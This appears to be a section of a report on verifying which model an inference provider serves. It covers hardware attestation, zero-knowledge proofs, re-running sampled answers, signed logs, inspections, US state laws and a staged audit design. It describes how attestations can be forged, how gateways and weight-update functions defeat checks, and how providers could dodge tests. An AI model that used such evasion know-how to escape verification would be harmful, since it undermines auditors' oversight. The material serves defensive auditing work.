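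1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. Whoever wrote the serving software publishes its source code and a hash of the finished program.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected environment. That software then hashes the weights.
3. The caller sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The environment returns a signed statement containing the hashes, the nonce and its own public encryption key. The GPU signs a separate report.
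5. The caller checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, the hashes against the published values, and the nonce against the one it sent.
6. The caller encrypts its prompt so that only the software it has just checked can read it.

The nonce stops the provider from replaying an old statement. Without the last step, the provider could run the claimed model on one server to produce attestations and send the actual prompts to a cheaper model elsewhere.

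*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) writes the statement about the model as

σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

Signing every answer with the hardware would be slow, so that design creates a signing key inside the environment, has the hardware attest to the key once, and signs later statements with it. It also hashes the weights only once, at startup.

The processor measures the software directly but relies on that software to measure the weights, so a weight hash is only as trustworthy as the program that computed it. For this reason, Cai and colleagues, who recommend trusted hardware, say that attestation also needs open-source serving software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. They add that attestation moves the auditor's trust from the provider to the chip maker.

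A hash is stricter than any fingerprint because changing a single weight changes the hash. Attestation could have shown whether Mistral's endpoint was serving the advertised release or the later one, and it would also detect a 4-bit copy. But different hashes don't show whether two models are nearly identical or unrelated.

### What it costs and who offers it

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead for Llama 3 8B on a single H100. Throughput fell by 15 percent when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3 percent when it handled 64 at once. The 3 percent figure matters more to a provider, which serves many customers together and charges by the token. The time to first token rose by 9 percent with one request and 16 percent with 64.

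Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai found an overhead of about 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's newer B200 chips with well-configured software. With standard serving software, the loss was sometimes 30 to 40 percent. Much of the difference comes from the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to every command. In a synthetic test, generating one step of output took 181 commands. Sending them separately made the protected system take 2.4 times as long as an unprotected one. Recording the commands and launching them together reduced the slowdown to 4 percent. The measurements don't include the time attestation takes.

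Few providers offer attestation. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among those that do, and estimates that protected providers handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Cohere announced its own version in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*), and OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technology. These companies mainly promote it as a way to keep prompts private. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data, but this is separate from verifying the weights it loads.

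A public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, checks providers' attestations automatically every day. In results from May 2026, only one of 22 listed models passed every check that its setup required. Some of the others had timed out or were no longer available, so this figure does not measure cheating. The registry also records a substitution that attestation checks caught on 5 May. A client program had requested DeepSeek V3.1 through NEAR AI, but a comparison of model names showed it was getting Qwen3.5 122B.

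### Attacks on the hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can extract the keys that sign its attestations, using less than $1,000 of equipment. They forged attestations for Intel's protected environments and passed Nvidia's attestation while running the workload without any protection. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope for their products, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in existing chips with an update. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, which needs no physical access, that extracts attestation secrets from AMD's first generation of processors with protected environments.

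Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who trusts the provider and fears hackers. It makes less sense for an auditor who suspects the provider, because a provider that owns its servers can open them. A provider that rents servers from a large cloud company would have to get past that company's guards or persuade its staff to help.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats who has custody of a machine as a separate question from what the machine is running. According to this assessment, an Intel attestation from Google's cloud doesn't show that the machine is in a Google data centre, whereas Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations identify the operator. Intel has published a scheme that lets operators sign for the specific machines they control, but had not released the tools for it when the assessment appeared.

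Despite these attacks, attestation still makes cheating harder and riskier. Evidence of a forged attestation would also be evidence of intent, whereas a provider might load the wrong model by accident.

### What attestation leaves open

An attestation covers only what the protected environment measures. A gateway that can read the prompt can add instructions before forwarding it. The serving software could also read its system prompt from a file that nobody hashed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* ties its statements to both the model and the system prompt. An auditor who cares about configuration should ask for statements tied to both, and to the precision and reasoning setting.

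A protected gateway may also forward calls to an unsuitable server. In May, the registry reported that NEAR AI's gateway accepted any up-to-date Intel environment because the operator had not set a list of approved software. A caller could therefore verify the gateway without knowing what software the server behind it was running.

Miller describes two incidents from November in which the protection failed for ordinary reasons. Phala had left a production server in a developer mode that bypassed it. At NEAR AI, an attacker got in through a function for updating the model's weights and exploited flaws in the provider's software to run malicious code inside the protected environment. Such a function is also a problem for identification, since an operator could use it to load different weights after the software has hashed the original ones.

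Publishing source code helps only if somebody reads it carefully. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a flaw in Venice's encryption.

Attestation also can't show that a model is safe. If the published hash belongs to a model with a dangerous hidden behaviour, the hardware will confirm that that model is running. The auditor needs a separate record linking the hash to the weights that evaluators tested.

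Attestation can identify an endpoint only while the operator leaves it on, and its absence is ambiguous because many honest providers lack the hardware. It might be better for each server to add a fresh attestation to a public log whenever it starts or changes its software, so that auditors would notice gaps. Miller describes public logs that already keep some of this history. But a log would show only that the right weights were running somewhere. To link them to a particular answer, the server would have to sign that answer too.

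### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows mathematically that an answer came from a particular computation, without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights. It supplies a proof with each answer that those weights produced that output from the caller's prompt. The guarantee rests on cryptography, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or whoever has the machine.

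The proofs are usually quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the systems that produce them. An older system, zkLLM, takes almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems prove a whole generated reply at once. Attestable, which developed the fastest system in the survey, reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100.

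Another way to save work is to prove only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 pieces, fixes all of them with commitments and proves five. Verification took 46 seconds, but the whole inference took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent recording the computation in a provable form. If the five pieces are chosen at random, a provider that faked half of the 163 would escape detection about 3 percent of the time, while one that faked a single piece would escape 97 percent of the time.

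*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a proof method that is faster but provides less certainty. For Llama 2 7B, it produces a proof in a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and it relies on different models' computations being distinguishable rather than on cryptography alone.

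A valid proof can fail to identify the model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that some proofs show only that some set of weights would produce the answer, and those may not be the advertised weights. The verifier therefore has to compare the commitment with the one announced for the model, as *NanoZK* (2026) does.

### Re-running answers

An auditor with the reference weights can also check a provider's answers by recomputing them. Rounding noise prevents an exact comparison, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each token departs from the one the reference model would have produced.

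Their main method uses the fact that sampling is only random until someone knows the seed, the number that starts the random generator. Many serving programs sample by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total:

z_i = l_i + T g_i

Here l_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. For each token, the verifier calculates

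d = z_best − z_returned

which is zero when the choices agree. Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.41 for "blue" and 2.40 for "teal". If the provider returned "teal", d is only 0.01, and rounding could explain it. If the total for "teal" were 0.41, d would be 2, which is much harder to explain. The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

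More than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest providers and verifiers. The method could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's working memory was stored at 8 bits. The smallest changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from several types of chip. For Qwen3 30B, variation between chips hid a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1.

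The verifier must know the provider's seed and reproduce its sampling method. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that the two sides must share details such as how the server uses speculative decoding. At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so customers can already check open models this way without the provider's help.

Re-running, like the rank test on a customer's past answers, gives the provider no test query to recognise. If the provider uses a substitute model for 10 percent of answers and the auditor checks 30 at random, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one came from the substitute. But each sampled answer has to be long enough to test by itself, because averaging it with genuine ones would hide the difference.

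For a closed model, someone has to hold the weights on the auditor's behalf, such as a trusted third party or the provider itself under supervision.

### Logs and visits

If the provider supplies the answers for checking, it could leave out the ones that a substitute model produced. A signed log prevents this, as long as customers can confirm that their own answers are in it. For every answer, the provider records the time, the seed, and hashes of the prompt, the answer, the weights and the configuration. It can then hash the entries, hash the results in pairs until one value remains, and sign only that value, because changing any entry would change it.

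Phala's *Private Inference* already advertises a signed receipt with every response. Without attestation or re-running the computation, a log records only what the provider claimed at the time. But the provider can't change that claim afterward, so an investigator can test it months later.

An inspector can also visit the provider, choose servers at random, watch staff hash the weights, read the system prompt and re-run a sample of logged answers. This suits closed models because the weights never leave the building. A visit shows only what those servers were running that day, and the inspector has to know that the provider has no other servers.

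| Method | Extra cost | What it proves | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | About 1% to 3% of throughput if well configured | Which software and weights a protected server loaded | Chip makers, the software's authors and whoever has the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | From a fraction of a second per token to hours per answer | That committed weights produced one answer | Whoever linked the commitment to the model |
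| Re-running | Less than generating the sampled answers again | That those answers fit the reference weights and settings | Whoever holds the reference weights |
| Signed log | Very little | What the provider claimed at the time | The provider, unless another method confirms the entries |
| Supervised visit | Staff time | What the chosen servers were running that day | The inspector, and the provider's list of servers |

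### What current laws require

Identification matters to regulators because they increasingly rely on safety evaluations. *Trust from afar* points out that such evaluations assume the provider is serving users the model it claims to serve. If a company tests one model and deploys another, regulators can learn little from the evaluation about the risks users face.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, so they make the first judgement themselves. A developer may not make a materially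 false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

None of these provisions requires a developer to prove that the model it serves is the one it assessed. Misrepresenting the deployed model could break the rule on false statements, but someone would have to find evidence that the developer had done so.

New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same general template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, groups both states' laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all of them generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results.

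Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Like California's law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Auditors would have good reason to test that explanation by comparing the weights and configuration that evaluators examined with those on the company's servers.

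These laws also don't cover every provider. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train a frontier model, so a reseller that has never done either falls outside the definition. Yet the highest rates of apparent substitution come from studies of resellers. Customers of such resellers have to rely on contracts and other laws.

### A staged audit

Demanding proof from every provider would be expensive, and outside tests alone would miss a provider that recognises them, so an audit can use both in stages. Before the audit, when evaluators test a model, they should record hashes of its weights and system prompt, along with its precision, reasoning setting and sampling settings. Auditors need this record to check whether the model a provider attests to is the one that was evaluated.

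The auditor screens every endpoint from outside by asking cheap fingerprinting questions and checking token counts. At the price of Parikh's first round, testing 1,000 endpoints would cost about $70. With the earlier example's base rate and error rates, the test would flag 86 of them, including 38 that run a substitute model.

The auditor repeats the test with private questions, matches the settings and compares the endpoint with other hosts. If the second round's errors were independent of the first round's, about 36 substitutes and two honest endpoints would remain. The auditor then gives the provider a chance to explain.

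An auditor who can compel proof demands evidence that addresses the remaining doubt. For an open model, re-running logged answers may be enough. For a closed model, the auditor can compare an attested hash with the evaluators' record, or send an inspector if the provider lacks the hardware for attestation. For an endpoint like the one for Kimi K2.5, the provider would have to prove both the weights and the reasoning setting.

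The auditor should also demand proof from some endpoints that passed the first two stages. Otherwise a provider that reliably recognises test questions would never be asked for proof. If the auditor picks 5 percent of endpoints at random every quarter, an endpoint that serves the wrong model continuously for three years has a 46 percent chance of being picked at least once. The demand should cover answers already in the log, so that the provider can't pass by restoring the right model when the notice arrives.

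Auditors need the power to demand proof from the provider. A regulator can get that power from a statute, a customer from a contract, and a gateway from its conditions for listing a provider. The same document should specify what happens if the provider refuses. The right response depends on the stakes. A hospital might stop using an endpoint until the provider supplies proof, while a company using it to draft advertisements could keep using it and rely on outside tests.

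### Providers' objections

Providers can reasonably object to the cost, since switching on protection might reduce throughput by a third for a provider running standard software. But measurements on B200 chips suggest that better configuration removes most of that loss, and a provider with unsuitable hardware could offer to have answers re-run instead. A verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say often gives three to five times the throughput of generating it. Checking 1 percent of answers would therefore add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 percent to the computing bill, plus the cost of storing records. Those records would contain customers' prompts, so the provider would need the customers' consent or a protected place to run the check.

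Secrecy is a weaker objection for weights than for software. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, and protected hardware can help keep them secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with Tinfoil on loading a proprietary model onto outside infrastructure without exposing it. Serving software is harder because a hash proves little if no outsider has read the program, and a provider may regard its optimisations as trade secrets. An independent auditor could read the source code in confidence and publish only its hash, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact trade secrets from written disclosures if they explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years.

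Requiring advance approval would be unworkable because providers update their software frequently and may need to fix a security flaw within hours. Each fix changes the software's hash, but providers can log the new hash automatically, and NEAR AI already publishes changes to its software configuration on a public blockchain. The provider could deploy an urgent fix immediately and explain it afterwards. A fix that left the weights and configuration unchanged would need only a brief check. If the log showed new weights or a new system prompt, evaluators would know that their earlier results may no longer apply.
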